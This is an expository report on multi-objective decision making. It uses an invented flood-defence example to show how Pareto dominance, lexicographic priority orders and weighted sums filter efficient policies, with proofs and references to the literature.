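# Ranking objectives to filter Pareto-optimal policies: what is kept and what is lost

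## Policies, objectives and the Pareto frontier

Multi-objective decision making is the study of choices in which the decision maker has several objectives and cannot fully achieve them all. A town planning its flood defences, for example, wants safe streets, low costs and a healthy riverbank, but the plan that does best on one of these usually does worse on another. The standard approach starts by removing every option for which some other option is at least as good on all objectives and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, named after the Italian economist and engineer Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). The frontier often contains too many options to choose from, and a common way to shorten it is to rank the objectives by importance. There are several methods for doing this, and they keep different options.

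A policy is a course of action open to the decision maker. It may be one act, such as raising a river wall by a metre, or a rule for every situation, such as opening a sluice onto farmland whenever the river passes a certain height. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses the word in the second sense, where a policy determines the action at each time step. It gives each policy a list of values, one for each objective, whereas ordinary optimisation needs only one number. An objective is something the decision maker wants more of. Higher scores are always better here, so cost is scored as savings.

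### Nine flood-defence policies

Suppose the town has scored nine possible policies from 0 to 100 on each of three objectives. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Safety | Savings | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 95 | 20 | 30 |
| P2 | 95 | 15 | 60 |
| P3 | 94 | 60 | 40 |
| P4 | 90 | 70 | 55 |
| P5 | 85 | 40 | 80 |
| P6 | 80 | 85 | 50 |
| P7 | 70 | 90 | 35 |
| P8 | 60 | 65 | 95 |
| P9 | 88 | 65 | 45 |

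One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. P4 dominates P9 because it scores 90 against 88 on safety, 70 against 65 on savings and 55 against 45 on habitat. The town has no reason to pick P9 while P4 is available, whichever objective it cares about most.

A policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no available policy dominates it. The other eight policies are all efficient. P7 alone has the highest savings and P8 alone has the highest habitat score, so no policy dominates either of them. P1 and P2 share the top safety score, so each could be dominated only by the other, but P1 saves more and P2 is better for habitat. Only P1 and P2 are at least as safe as P3, and both save far less. Only P1, P2 and P3 are at least as safe as P4, and all three save less. Only P8 equals or exceeds P5's habitat score of 80, and it is much less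 safe. Only P7 saves at least as much as P6, and it is less safe.

The Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient policies, or the set of their scores. In *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2014) call the options the "efficient set" and the scores the "Pareto front", because two options with identical scores are two members of the set but one point on the front. No two of the flood policies have identical scores, so this report uses "Pareto frontier" for both.

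Whether a policy is efficient depends on which policies and objectives are listed. If a landowner blocks P4, P9 becomes efficient, because no other policy dominates it. Adding an objective can also make a dominated policy efficient. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, includes a performance table in which two of six options are dominated. It advises against deleting them yet, because cost is not among the criteria and a dominated option may be cheaper. Even with the right objectives, errors in the scores can keep the best option off the frontier.

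### Why dominance leaves so many

The British government's 2009 manual *Multi-criteria analysis* states that "In practice, dominance is rare," so this check rules out few policies. The manual explains that this is because dominance makes no assumption about which criteria matter more. A policy that is much worse than another on seven objectives but slightly better on the eighth therefore survives.

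Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, put a number on it. Take two policies at random, assume that the objectives are independent and ignore ties. The first policy is better on any one objective with probability 1/2, so it is better on all $m$ of them with probability $(1/2)^m$. The same goes for the second. The chance that one of the two dominates the other is therefore

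$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}}$$

which is 1/2 with two objectives, 1/4 with three and 1/512 with ten. Conflict between the objectives lowers it further. The nine flood policies form 36 pairs, so independence would predict about nine cases of dominance. There is one, because in this table each objective tends to come at the expense of the other two.

Allmendinger and colleagues also counted efficient solutions directly, on randomly generated test problems in which a solution consists of ten yes-or-no choices, so each problem has 1,024 solutions. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were efficient with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. Among ten solutions drawn at random, about 30% were undominated with two objectives, 50% with three and over 90% with six or more. These are artificial problems with roughly independent objectives, and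 the efficient share can be smaller in real problems where objectives move together. Still, *Multi-criteria analysis* gives six to twenty as the typical number of criteria in a public decision, and over that range the dominance check goes from weak to nearly useless.

Doubling the list of policies makes about four times as many pairs to check for dominance, but adding two objectives cuts the chance of dominance in each pair to a quarter, so the expected number of dominated pairs stays about the same. With a thousand random policies and twenty objectives, the formula predicts about one dominated pair in the whole list. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) gives a rigorous version of this result for points distributed uniformly in a cube. If the number of objectives grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points, at the right rate, the number of dominated points settles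 to a finite random count as the list grows.

In the flood table, P1 and P2 tie for best on safety alone. When savings are added, five policies are efficient: P1, P3, P4, P6 and P7. Adding habitat brings back P2 and also brings in P5 and P8. Emmerich and Deutz give a similar example with cars, in which a stretch limousine that is slower and more expensive than a BMW joins the frontier once the buyer also wants a long car. Their claim that a new objective always enlarges the frontier is slightly too strong. A new objective can also leave the frontier unchanged, or remove a policy, though only by breaking an exact tie on all the old objectives. P2, for example, drops out when savings are added because P1 is equally safe and saves more.

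### What more it takes to choose

Dominance assumes only that more of each objective is better. Roijers and colleagues explain why this assumption justifies discarding dominated policies but no others. Any rule that turns a policy's scores into a single number, and raises that number whenever a score improves, will rank a dominating policy above the one it dominates. But one rule of this kind grades policies mainly by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, and with suitable weights it can rank any efficient policy first. To narrow down its eight flood policies, the town therefore has to add information about what it wants, such as a ranking of objectives.

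The most familiar form is a set of weights. A weighted sum multiplies each score by the weight of its objective and adds up the results:

$$V = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + w_3 v_3$$

Here $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the policy's scores, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for habitat, P4 gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 55 = 77, the highest total in the table, followed by P6 with 75.5. The weights act as exchange rates between objectives, so here one point of safety is worth two and a half points of habitat.

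That is much more than most people mean when they call safety the most important objective. The Government Analysis Function describes setting weights from the names of the criteria as a beginner's mistake. Its example is safety, which people weight very highly even when the options barely differ in how safe they are. It recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much the move from the worst to the best level on each criterion matters to them. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, also British government guidance, calls this step critical. In the flood table, safety runs from 60 to 95 and savings from 15 to 90, so a point on one scale may not mean the same as a point on the other.

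Adding up unweighted scores treats all the criteria as equally important. *Multi-criteria analysis* therefore advises officials against 0-to-100 scores, which readers may be tempted to add up, unless they intend to go on to proper weighting. In the flood table, adding up the scores would lead readers to choose P8, which has the highest total (220) but the lowest safety score.

Weighted sums can also miss efficient policies. Each of the eight efficient flood policies comes first for some choice of weights, but this doesn't hold in general. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining firm with one site for each of two minerals and a third site that has some of both. If the sites yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the mixed site is efficient, and the firm may well prefer it to keep two kinds of customer happy. But with weights that sum to 1, the mixed site always scores 4, while the better of the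 other two scores at least 5.

### Before, during or after the search

In the flood example, the frontier can be read off a table. In larger problems, finding the efficient policies takes a long computation, and the decision maker can state preferences at different points in it. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) follows a common classification of the methods. A priori methods start from the preferences and search only for the policy that suits those preferences. Interactive methods alternate between presenting solutions and collecting the decision maker's reactions. A posteriori methods compute a large set of efficient solutions and leave the choice to the decision maker. Pruning methods reduce that set to a shortlist.

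The town can use a ranking at any of these points, which differ in how much it knows when it commits itself. Stating the ranking first saves the engineers work, because they need to find only what it favours, but the council then never sees what it turned down. Roijers and colleagues argue for waiting because it is harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. In their example, a new train line would spoil a fine view, and nobody can say beforehand what the view is worth, least of all a committee whose members disagree. Waiting can also help because the missing information sometimes arrives later. A transport planner who must pay for pollution at a daily market price can work out a set of policies in advance and pick one each morning when the price is known.

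Interactive methods sit between the two. A council that has put safety first, and then sees P1 beside P4, may decide to give up five points of safety for fifty points of savings. *ParetoChat* (2026) points out that these methods spare people the full list but assume that the decision maker can supply stable preferences in whatever form the method requires. This assumption is awkward because one reason to show people options is to let them change their minds.

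*A review of Pareto pruning methods for multi-objective optimization* separates preference-based pruning from other kinds, such as diversity-based pruning. Applying a ranking to a finished frontier is preference-based. It can produce a much shorter list than a method that aims for variety, but it can also remove whole regions of the frontier that the decision maker would have wanted to see.

### One ranking, several filters

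Suppose the council now ranks safety first, then savings, then habitat. The engineers still do not know which policies to keep, because the ranking can be read in several ways. Under strict priority, savings matter only between policies exactly tied on safety, and P1 wins. If the council treats safety scores within five points of the best as tied, P1 to P4 are compared on savings, and P4 wins. If it meant that a safety score of 80 is enough and anything higher adds nothing, P6 wins. If it meant only that safety should weigh at least as much as savings, and savings at least as much as habitat, then equal weights are allowed and even P8 stays on the list. If the council instead puts safety first but leaves savings and habitat unranked, strict priority for safety keeps both P1 and P2.

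## How a strict priority order filters the frontier

A strict priority order compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

### The sequential algorithm

The usual way to find the winner is to solve one ordinary maximisation problem per objective. Number the objectives from most to least important, and let $X_0$ be the set of all available policies. At step $k$, find the best score on objective $k$ among the policies still in the running, and keep only those that reach it:

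$$b_k = \max_{x \in X_{k-1}} v_k(x), \qquad X_k = \{x \in X_{k-1} : v_k(x) = b_k\}$$

With $m$ objectives, the procedure returns $X_m$. For the ranking safety, savings, habitat, the first step gives $b_1 = 95$ and keeps P1 and P2, and the second gives $b_2 = 20$ and keeps only P1. The third step can't change anything, so in practice the procedure ends once one solution is left, as in *Application of tropical optimization for solving multicriteria problems of pairwise comparisons* (2022).

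*ParetoChat* writes the algorithm with equality constraints instead of sets, so each new problem fixes the earlier objectives at their best values. This form is useful when there are too many policies to list, because an engineer can add the constraint "safety = 95" to an optimisation program without knowing which policies satisfy it.

The town does not need to remove dominated policies first, since P9 drops out at the first step anyway. Nor does it need to put the objectives on comparable scales, because the algorithm only checks which of two scores on the same objective is higher. If the engineers measured safety in expected deaths avoided, and this put the policies in the same order with the same ties, P1 would still win. With a weighted sum, rescaling an objective without adjusting the weights can change the winner. The drawback of the strict order is that it ignores how large the differences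 are.

*Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier, 2022) describes how some airlines build their pilots' monthly schedules this way. Pilots bid on the flights and rest periods they want. Each pilot's score for the resulting schedule is one objective, and seniority determines the ranking. The airline finds the highest score that the most senior pilot can get, fixes that score, finds the highest score still possible for the second most senior, and continues down the list.

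### All six orders

Ogunleye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Homotopy Continuation Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization*, class the lexicographic method as a priori, meaning that the objectives are ranked before the algorithm runs. A council that has not settled on a ranking could run the algorithm for every possible one, of which there are six for three objectives.

| Order of priority | Left after step 1 | Left after step 2 | Winner |
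|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, savings, habitat | P1, P2 | P1 | P1 |
| Safety, habitat, savings | P1, P2 | P2 | P2 |
| Savings, safety, habitat | P7 | P7 | P7 |
| Savings, habitat, safety | P7 | P7 | P7 |
| Habitat, safety, savings | P8 | P8 | P8 |
| Habitat, savings, safety | P8 | P8 | P8 |

In four of the orders, the top objective alone determines the choice, and in the other two, the second objective breaks a tie. The lowest-ranked objective never affects the choice, because no two policies in the table tie on two objectives.

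P3, P4, P5 and P6 are all efficient, but none of them wins under any order. A policy survives the first step only if it is best or joint best on the top objective, and none of these four is best or joint best on any objective. P3 comes closest, at one point below the top safety score. Whether losing them is a mistake depends on what the council meant by its ranking.

A policy can also tie for best on the top objective and still be filtered out. Suppose the engineers add a policy that scores 95 on safety, 18 on savings and 45 on habitat. It is efficient and ties with P1 and P2 on safety, but P1 beats it if savings rank second, and P2 beats it if habitat ranks second.

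Junker (2004), in *Preference-Based Search and Multi-Criteria Optimization*, calls the policies that win under some order "extreme solutions". Junker's running example is a program that suggests holidays. If it handles the criteria in a strict order, it may propose a cheap, low-quality holiday and an expensive, high-quality one, but nothing in between.

Junker's sample hotel catalogue lists six cities with a price, a quality grade and a distance, where low prices and short distances are better. For a single stay, putting price first selects Athens (price 60, quality 1, distance 4), and putting quality first selects London (100, 5, 2). Putting distance first leaves London, Munich and Nice tied. Quality as the second priority then selects London, while price leaves Munich and Nice, which have identical scores (90, 4, 2). Barcelona (70, 2, 3) and Florence (80, 3, 3) are also efficient, but no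 order selects them.

### Why the winner is efficient, and what happens if you stop early

Every policy that survives all $m$ steps is efficient. Suppose instead that some policy $y$ dominates a survivor $x$. Then $y$ is at least as good as $x$ on every objective and better on at least one. Let $k$ be the highest-ranked objective on which their scores differ. The two policies tie on every objective ranked above $k$, so $y$ also survived the first $k-1$ steps. Since $y$ scores higher than $x$ on objective $k$, $x$ was eliminated at step $k$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ survived.

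The proof needs all the objectives, because $x$ and $y$ may differ only on the last one. Suppose the town considers building P1 with a concrete bank instead of a planted one, which leaves safety at 95 and savings at 20 but cuts habitat from 30 to 10. Both versions remain after the safety and savings steps. If the council stops there and picks one by lot, it may choose the concrete version, which P1 dominates and the habitat step would have removed.

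Even if the filtering stops early, no policy can beat a survivor of the first step on every objective at once, because none beats it on the first objective. If only one policy is left, stopping is harmless, because that policy would survive the remaining steps too.

In large problems it can be hard to tell whether only one policy is left. An optimisation program usually reports one best solution without indicating whether others exist. Accepting that solution breaks any tie arbitrarily, before the lower objectives are considered. Tellache and colleagues describe this flaw in a scheduling method that Gamache and colleagues developed for Air Canada in 1998. The method picked one best-scoring schedule for each pilot in turn, but several schedules can give a senior pilot the same score, and the one picked might use up flights that a junior pilot wanted. An exact method by Achour and colleagues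 in 2007 avoided this by keeping all of a senior pilot's best-scoring schedules open until only one remained possible. The sequential algorithm does the same when it passes on the best score instead of a chosen policy.

### How many policies can win

Policies that remain after all the steps of one order tie on every objective, so each order returns a single point on the frontier. Since $m$ objectives can be ranked in $m! = m \times (m-1) \times \dots \times 1$ ways, strict priority can return at most $m!$ different points, which is 6 for three objectives and 120 for five.

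Strict priority can reach this limit. Suppose there are three objectives and six policies, each of which assigns the scores 10, 5 and 0 to the objectives in a different order. Any ranking selects the policy that scores 10 on the top-ranked objective, 5 on the second-ranked and 0 on the third-ranked, so each policy wins under exactly one ranking. The same construction works for any number of objectives.

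Lower-ranked objectives matter only when policies tie for best on the top one. If each objective has a single best policy, the top objective alone decides the winner, and the order of the rest makes no difference. There are then at most $m$ winners across all orders, one for each choice of top objective, and fewer if one policy is best on several. The flood table has four winners instead of three because P1 and P2 tie for best on safety.

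Strict priority orders can discard most of the efficient solutions when there are many objectives. In the twenty-objective test problems of Allmendinger and colleagues, nearly all of the 1,024 solutions were efficient. If each objective in such a problem has a single best solution, all possible strict orders together return at most twenty solutions.

In *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Bachtler (2026) proves that each winner is also an extreme point, meaning that its scores are not a weighted average of other achievable scores. Textbooks typically prove only that the winners are efficient. Bachtler set out to prove results that the field uses without a proper reference, and found that a source cited for this result covered only a special case.

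The winner's scores cannot be the average of two different points that are each achievable or an average of achievable scores. Neither point could exceed the winner on the first objective, because the winner has the maximum, so both must equal that maximum for their average to equal it. Among points that tie on the first objective, the same reasoning applies to the second, and so on down the list. Both points would therefore have exactly the winner's scores, so they would be the same point.

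P4 is an extreme point in Bachtler's geometric sense but isn't one of Junker's extreme solutions, so the converse fails. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, P4 alone has the highest weighted sum in the flood table, which is only possible for an extreme point.

### When finite weights give the same answer

A weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority order if the weights fall steeply enough. In the flood table, weights of 300 for safety, 7 for savings and 1 for habitat rank all nine policies in the same order as strict priority does. P1 scores 300 × 95 + 7 × 20 + 30 = 28,670, P2 scores 28,665, P3 scores 28,660, and the other six score lower. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.974, 0.023 and 0.003.

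Two comparisons determine how large the weights must be. P1 scores 5 points higher than P2 on savings but 30 lower on habitat, so with a habitat weight of 1, the savings weight must exceed 6. P1 scores only 1 point higher than P3 on safety, but 40 lower on savings and 10 lower on habitat. With a savings weight of 7, the safety weight must therefore exceed 40 × 7 + 10 = 290.

Such weights exist for any finite list of policies. Let $d$ be the smallest nonzero difference between two scores on the same objective, and let $R$ be the largest difference. Whenever strict priority prefers $x$ to $y$, $x$ leads by at least $d$ on the first objective where they differ, and it trails by at most $R$ on each objective below that. It is therefore enough to choose weights, starting from the bottom of the ranking, such that

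$$w_k\, d > R\,(w_{k+1} + \dots + w_m)$$

If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, then $d$ is 1 and $R$ is at most 100, and the weights 10,201, 101 and 1 work for every table with three objectives. For whole-number scores that start at zero, *On lexicographic approximations of integer programs* (2016) sets each weight to one more than the largest weighted total that the lower objectives can contribute. For objectives that are either met or not met, this rule gives powers of two.

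The smaller weights of 300, 7 and 1 match strict priority only for the table they were derived from. If a new survey raised P3's safety score from 94 to 94.9, P3's weighted total would be 28,930, higher than P1's, while strict priority would still choose P1. The safety weight would have to rise above 2,900 for P1 to score highest again.

Weights also exist for linear programs, in which every objective and constraint is linear in the quantities to be decided, such as metres of wall or hectares of wetland. A linear program can have infinitely many feasible solutions. But if the feasible set is bounded, it has flat sides and finitely many corners, and a weighted sum of the objectives always reaches its maximum at a corner. So again only finitely many solutions need to be compared. Sherali and Soyster proved in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that there is always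 some number $M$ for which the weights $1, 1/M, 1/M^2, \dots$ give the same solutions as the strict order.

The weights don't have to be exact, either. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), on a method for controlling machines by repeated optimisation, shows that in flat-sided problems the lexicographic winner is optimal for a whole region of weights. In the flood table, too, any savings weight above 6 works, as long as the safety weight is high enough to match.

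Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, point out that although a suitable $M$ exists, finding it can take longer than running the sequential algorithm, which needs no $M$ and solves at most one linear program per objective. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, make the search easier with a formula that depends only on the coefficients of the objectives and constraints. Earlier bounds depended on the limits in the constraints, such as the size of the budget, so a new budget could require new weights.

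Suppose a council divides a budget between walls and wetland, and wants as much as possible for walls before it considers wetland. Weights of 3 for walls and 1 for wetland satisfy the formula for a budget of any size. Any wall weight above the wetland weight would work, because each pound moved to wetland takes one pound from walls. The flood table needs a much larger ratio between the weights because moving from P1 to P3 gains 40 points of savings and loses only one point of safety.

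With many objectives, the weights become too large to compute with. For the airline problem, Tellache and colleagues describe weights that grow by a fixed factor with each step up in seniority, and the factor depends on the highest score a pilot can get. Even if scores were whole numbers no higher than 9, so that a factor of 10 was enough, the most senior of 150 pilots would need a weight of $10^{149}$. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, so rounding would wipe out the preferences of everyone below roughly the sixteenth pilot. Both teams behind the earlier scheduling methods concluded that they had to handle the pilots one at a time.

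A third way, for linear programs, is to adapt the simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves from corner to corner of the feasible set and uses a number called a reduced cost to check whether a move would improve the objective. In 1982 Isermann replaced this number with a list of numbers, one per objective, and compared the lists lexicographically. The adapted method handles all the objectives in a single run and needs no weights. Tellache and colleagues built on this idea and solved most of their realistic Air France cases, with up to 100 pilots, in about an hour.

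### A frontier where finite weights fail

The argument for finite lists needs a smallest difference $d$, and a curved frontier has none. Suppose that two objectives have a frontier in the shape of a quarter-circle:

$$v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1, \qquad v_1, v_2 \ge 0$$

Strict priority for the first objective returns the endpoint (1, 0). A weighted sum with positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is highest at the point

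$$\left(\frac{w_1}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}},\ \frac{w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}\right)$$

The maximum has a positive second coordinate for any positive $w_2$, however small. With weights of 1,000 to 1, it is at about (0.9999995, 0.001). A larger ratio moves it closer to the endpoint but never onto it.

This is because, near the endpoint, a tiny loss in the first objective allows a much larger gain in the second. Raising the second objective from 0 to 0.01 lowers the first by only about 0.00005, so the gain is 200 times the loss. Raising it to just 0.001 gives a gain 2,000 times the loss. For any positive weights, some point near the endpoint therefore has a higher weighted sum than the endpoint itself. If the frontier were instead a chain of straight edges with a corner at every degree of the arc, the gain from leaving the endpoint would be at most about 115 times the loss, and weights that favored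 the first objective by more than that ratio would select the endpoint. Adding more corners raises this maximum ratio without limit.

Geoffrion defines an efficient point as *properly efficient* if such rates are bounded. *KKT conditions for optimization with generalized invex fuzzy functions* (2026) restates his theorem that a weighted sum with strictly positive weights returns only properly efficient points. The endpoint of the quarter-circle is efficient but not properly efficient, so no such weighted sum returns it. Rentmeesters, Tsai and Lin (1996), in *Theory of lexicographic multi-criteria optimization*, also distinguish lexicographic optimisation from methods restricted to proper optima.

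Bachtler's theorem still holds because setting $w_2$ to exactly zero returns the endpoint here, and his definition of a supported policy allows zero weights. But a zero weight removes the second objective from the calculation. When policies tie on the first objective, this is the same as stopping the algorithm early, and it can leave dominated policies among the candidates.

Infinitesimal weights avoid both problems. An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If the second objective has an infinitesimal weight, the endpoint of the quarter-circle scores highest, because every other point loses a real amount on the first objective and gains only an infinitesimal amount on the second. When policies tie on the first objective, the infinitesimal weight still separates them. Cococcioni and colleagues prove that such weights reproduce the strict order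 in linear programs, and they adapt the simplex method to work with them. *Informed deep hierarchical classification* (2024) states the equivalence for real-valued objectives in general, which covers curved frontiers. The computation can be slow. Tellache and colleagues report that when Cococcioni's group extended the method to problems with whole-number variables, an example with 200 objectives took about 32 hours.

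## Which efficient policies a strict order discards, and when that is a mistake

With safety ranked first, savings second and habitat third, strict priority leaves only P1. It discards seven other efficient policies, six of which save more than P1 and are better for habitat. The table shows what the town would gain or lose by choosing each of the seven instead of P1.

| Choice instead of P1 | Safety | Savings | Habitat |
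|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 0 | −5 | +30 |
| P3 | −1 | +40 | +10 |
| P4 | −5 | +50 | +25 |
| P5 | −10 | +20 | +50 |
| P6 | −15 | +65 | +20 |
| P7 | −25 | +70 | +5 |
| P8 | −35 | +45 | +65 |

P1 has the lowest habitat score of all nine policies and the second-lowest savings. This is common when objectives conflict, because getting the best score on one objective often requires much worse scores on the others.

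### How good policies drop out

Even an outstanding compromise can lose under every strict order. Suppose the engineers find a tenth policy that scores 94 on safety, 89 on savings and 94 on habitat. It is one point short of the best score on every objective, and it dominates P3, P4, P5, P6 and P9. Most people would choose it. But P1 and P2 beat it if safety comes first, P7 beats it if savings come first, and P8 beats it if habitat comes first, so it loses under all six orders.

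Rounding can determine whether the lower objectives affect the choice. If the engineers reported safety to one decimal place, the tie at 95 might turn out to be 94.8 for P1 and 95.3 for P2. P2 would then win on safety alone, however the council had ranked savings and habitat. The result could change in this way even though the town and its wishes had not. Finer safety measurements make exact ties rarer, so the strict order uses the lower objectives less often.

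No score on the other objectives can make up for P3's missing point of safety. P3 would lose even if it scored 100 for both savings and habitat, and it would also lose with a safety score of 94.99.

### The right ranking and the wrong policy

Whether these losses are mistakes depends on what the council wants, and it isn't enough that the council agrees with the ranking. Take the weights from the first section, 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for habitat. They put the objectives in the same order as the ranking, and they give the policies these totals:

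| P4 | P6 | P3 | P9 | P5 | P7 | P8 | P2 | P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 75.5 | 73 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 69 | 68.5 | 64 | 59.5 |

P1 comes last, well behind the other seven efficient policies and 13 points behind the dominated P9. The council would do better on average by picking one of the nine policies at random, which would give an average total of about 70. It would also do better by applying strict priority with its ranking reversed, since putting habitat first selects P8, with a total of 68.5.

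P1 is the right choice only if safety gets more than about 97% of the total weight, based on the comparisons with P2 and P3 in the previous section. A council that gave safety 90% of the weight would be treating it as by far the most important objective, but would still be wrong to choose P1.

The possible damage is easy to bound. Let $x$ be the strict-priority winner and $y$ any other policy. Since $y$ scores no higher than $x$ on the first objective, its advantage has to come from the others, and on a scale from 0 to 100

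$$V(y) - V(x) \le 100\,(1 - w_1)$$

With half of the weight on safety, the council can therefore lose up to 50 points. For example, if the choice is between (100, 0, 0), with a total of 50, and (99, 100, 100), with a total of 99.5, the strict order picks the first and loses 49.5 points. The bound is small only if the first objective has nearly all the weight. With less weight on it, the loss can still be small, depending on which policies are available.

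### The price of the last one per cent

On the quarter-circle of the previous section, where strict priority returns the endpoint (1, 0), the bargain it turns down is better still. Giving up 1% of the first objective moves the choice to about (0.99, 0.14), which buys 14% of the highest possible score on the second. In general, the gain in the second objective per unit lost in the first is

$$\frac{v_2}{1 - v_1} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + v_1}{1 - v_1}}$$

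which is about 14 at $v_1 = 0.99$, about 141 at $v_1 = 0.9999$, and has no upper limit near the endpoint.

Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, regarded points with unlimited rates as anomalies and devised the notion of proper efficiency to exclude them. The work began as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation and appeared in a journal in 1968. In full, the definition requires one number $M$ that works for every comparison between an efficient policy $x$ and the alternatives. Whenever another policy $y$ beats $x$ on some objective $i$, there is at least one objective $j$ on which $y$ is worse and for which

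$$\frac{v_i(y) - v_i(x)}{v_j(x) - v_j(y)} \le M$$

So every gain in one objective comes with a loss in another that is at least $1/M$ times as large. No $M$ is large enough for this to hold at the endpoint of the quarter-circle. Geoffrion argues that such a point "certainly seems undesirable" if the decision maker still wants more of the objective that could improve.

In 1950, Kuhn and Tucker had tried to exclude these points with a test based on the slopes of the objectives. Geoffrion gave a counterexample in which a single quantity $x \ge 0$ yields $x^2$ on one objective and $-x^3$ on the other. At $x = 0$ both slopes are zero, so the test does not exclude that point. But moving to $x = 0.01$ gains 100 times as much on the first objective as it loses on the second, and smaller moves have even higher ratios. Geoffrion's definition excludes the point because it is based on the actual gains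 and losses.

A finite table has finitely many ratios, so every efficient policy is properly efficient and the definition excludes none of them. The smallest $M$ that works is still informative. It is 40 for P1, because of P3, and 11 for P2, because switching to P4 gains 55 points of savings and loses 5 points each of safety and habitat. It is 3.75 for P3 and at most 3 for the other five. Strict priority for safety can select only P1 and P2, the two policies where switching to another would gain the most relative to what it loses.

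Geoffrion's proof that positive weights always lead to properly efficient points also gives a value for $M$: the number of objectives minus one, times the largest ratio between two weights. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this is 2 × 2.5 = 5. A policy that gained more than five points for each point it lost on every objective it worsened would have a higher weighted sum, so no alternative to the winning policy can do this. P4's figure is 1.5, well below the limit.

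*Towards multiobjective optimization and control of smart grids* (2019) gives an engineering example involving homes with solar panels and batteries. One cost measures how far the homes' average power demand strays from a reference profile, and the other measures how far it strays outside a permitted band. All efficient points are properly efficient except the two extreme ones, which are the strict-priority winners. In the paper's numerical results, putting all the weight on the band gives a band cost of 0.387 and a profile cost of 2.090. Shifting 5% of the weight to the profile cuts the profile cost by about 13%, to 1.821, and raises the band cost by less than 1%, to 0.390. The paper recommends calculating the bound on this trade-off so that a decision maker can see how much one cost could worsen, at most, for a small improvement in the other.

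Geoffrion shows that if the objectives are continuous and concave, and the set of options is closed and convex, there are properly efficient outcomes arbitrarily close to every improperly efficient one. A decision maker can therefore avoid an improperly efficient point with almost no sacrifice. For example, moving from the endpoint (1, 0) to (0.9999, 0.014) loses only 0.0001 on the first objective.

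Unlimited rates never arise in linear programs. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* proves that every efficient solution of a linear problem is properly efficient, a result that *Approximate Proper Efficiency in Vector Optimization via Benson's Approach* (2023) credits to Isermann. For ratios of linear functions, such as savings per household, the later paper lists extra conditions that researchers have developed for unbounded sets of options. But a limited rate can still be very good, and the linear result does not justify the council's refusal of P3, which turns down a rate of 40 to 1.

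### Preferences without an exchange rate

This assumes that the council would give up some safety for large enough savings. If it would not, the totals of 77 and 59.5 do not describe its preferences, and P1 is its best policy. The serious argument for strict priority is that some preferences may rule out any such trade.

Economists long tended to treat such preferences as a curiosity, partly because no ordinary utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options, can represent them. In 1954 Gérard Debreu set out conditions under which a preference has such a function, and the strict order on the plane became the standard example of a preference without one. *Decision Processes* (Suppes, 1955), a review of the volume that included Debreu's paper, already mentions the example.

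No real-valued function $U$ can represent strict priority for safety over savings if each can be any real number. If one did, there would be a gap between $U(s, 0)$ and $U(s, 1)$ at each safety level $s$, because the option with savings of 1 beats the option with savings of 0. The gaps for two different safety levels could not overlap, because everything at the higher level beats everything at the lower one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so each safety level would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

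This result is consistent with the weights of 300, 7 and 1 reproducing strict priority for the nine flood policies, because its proof relies on a continuum of safety levels. If the scores can take only countably many values, a utility function that represents the strict order always exists, though it need not be a weighted sum.

A strict order can be rational even though no utility function represents it. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) proves that comparing options by one criterion after another gives a complete and consistent ranking if each criterion does. It also cites Chipman's 1960 result that every preference can be represented by an ordered list of utility functions, where the first function that differs between two options determines their ranking. Strict priority over three objectives needs only three functions, so it is a simple preference by this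 standard.

The criteria in such a list can be much cruder than whole objectives. Mandler shows that a sequence of yes-or-no questions, applied in strict order, can generate any preference that has a utility function, including one with ordinary trade-offs. A council with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 could first ask whether a policy's weighted total is at least 76, and only P4 would pass. Strict order is harmless there, but it causes trouble in the flood table because each raw objective is its own criterion, so the smallest difference on one objective overrides any difference on those ranked below it.

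Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, identify the properties that distinguish these preferences from others. One is a weak form of continuity. If two options differ on every attribute, small changes to either don't reverse a strict preference between them. P1 and P3 differ on all three objectives, so shifting each score by less than half a point leaves P1 ahead. Small changes can reverse a preference only when two options tie on some objective, as P1 and P2 do on safety, where an extra hundredth of a point for P2 would put it ahead.

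### Any chance of disaster

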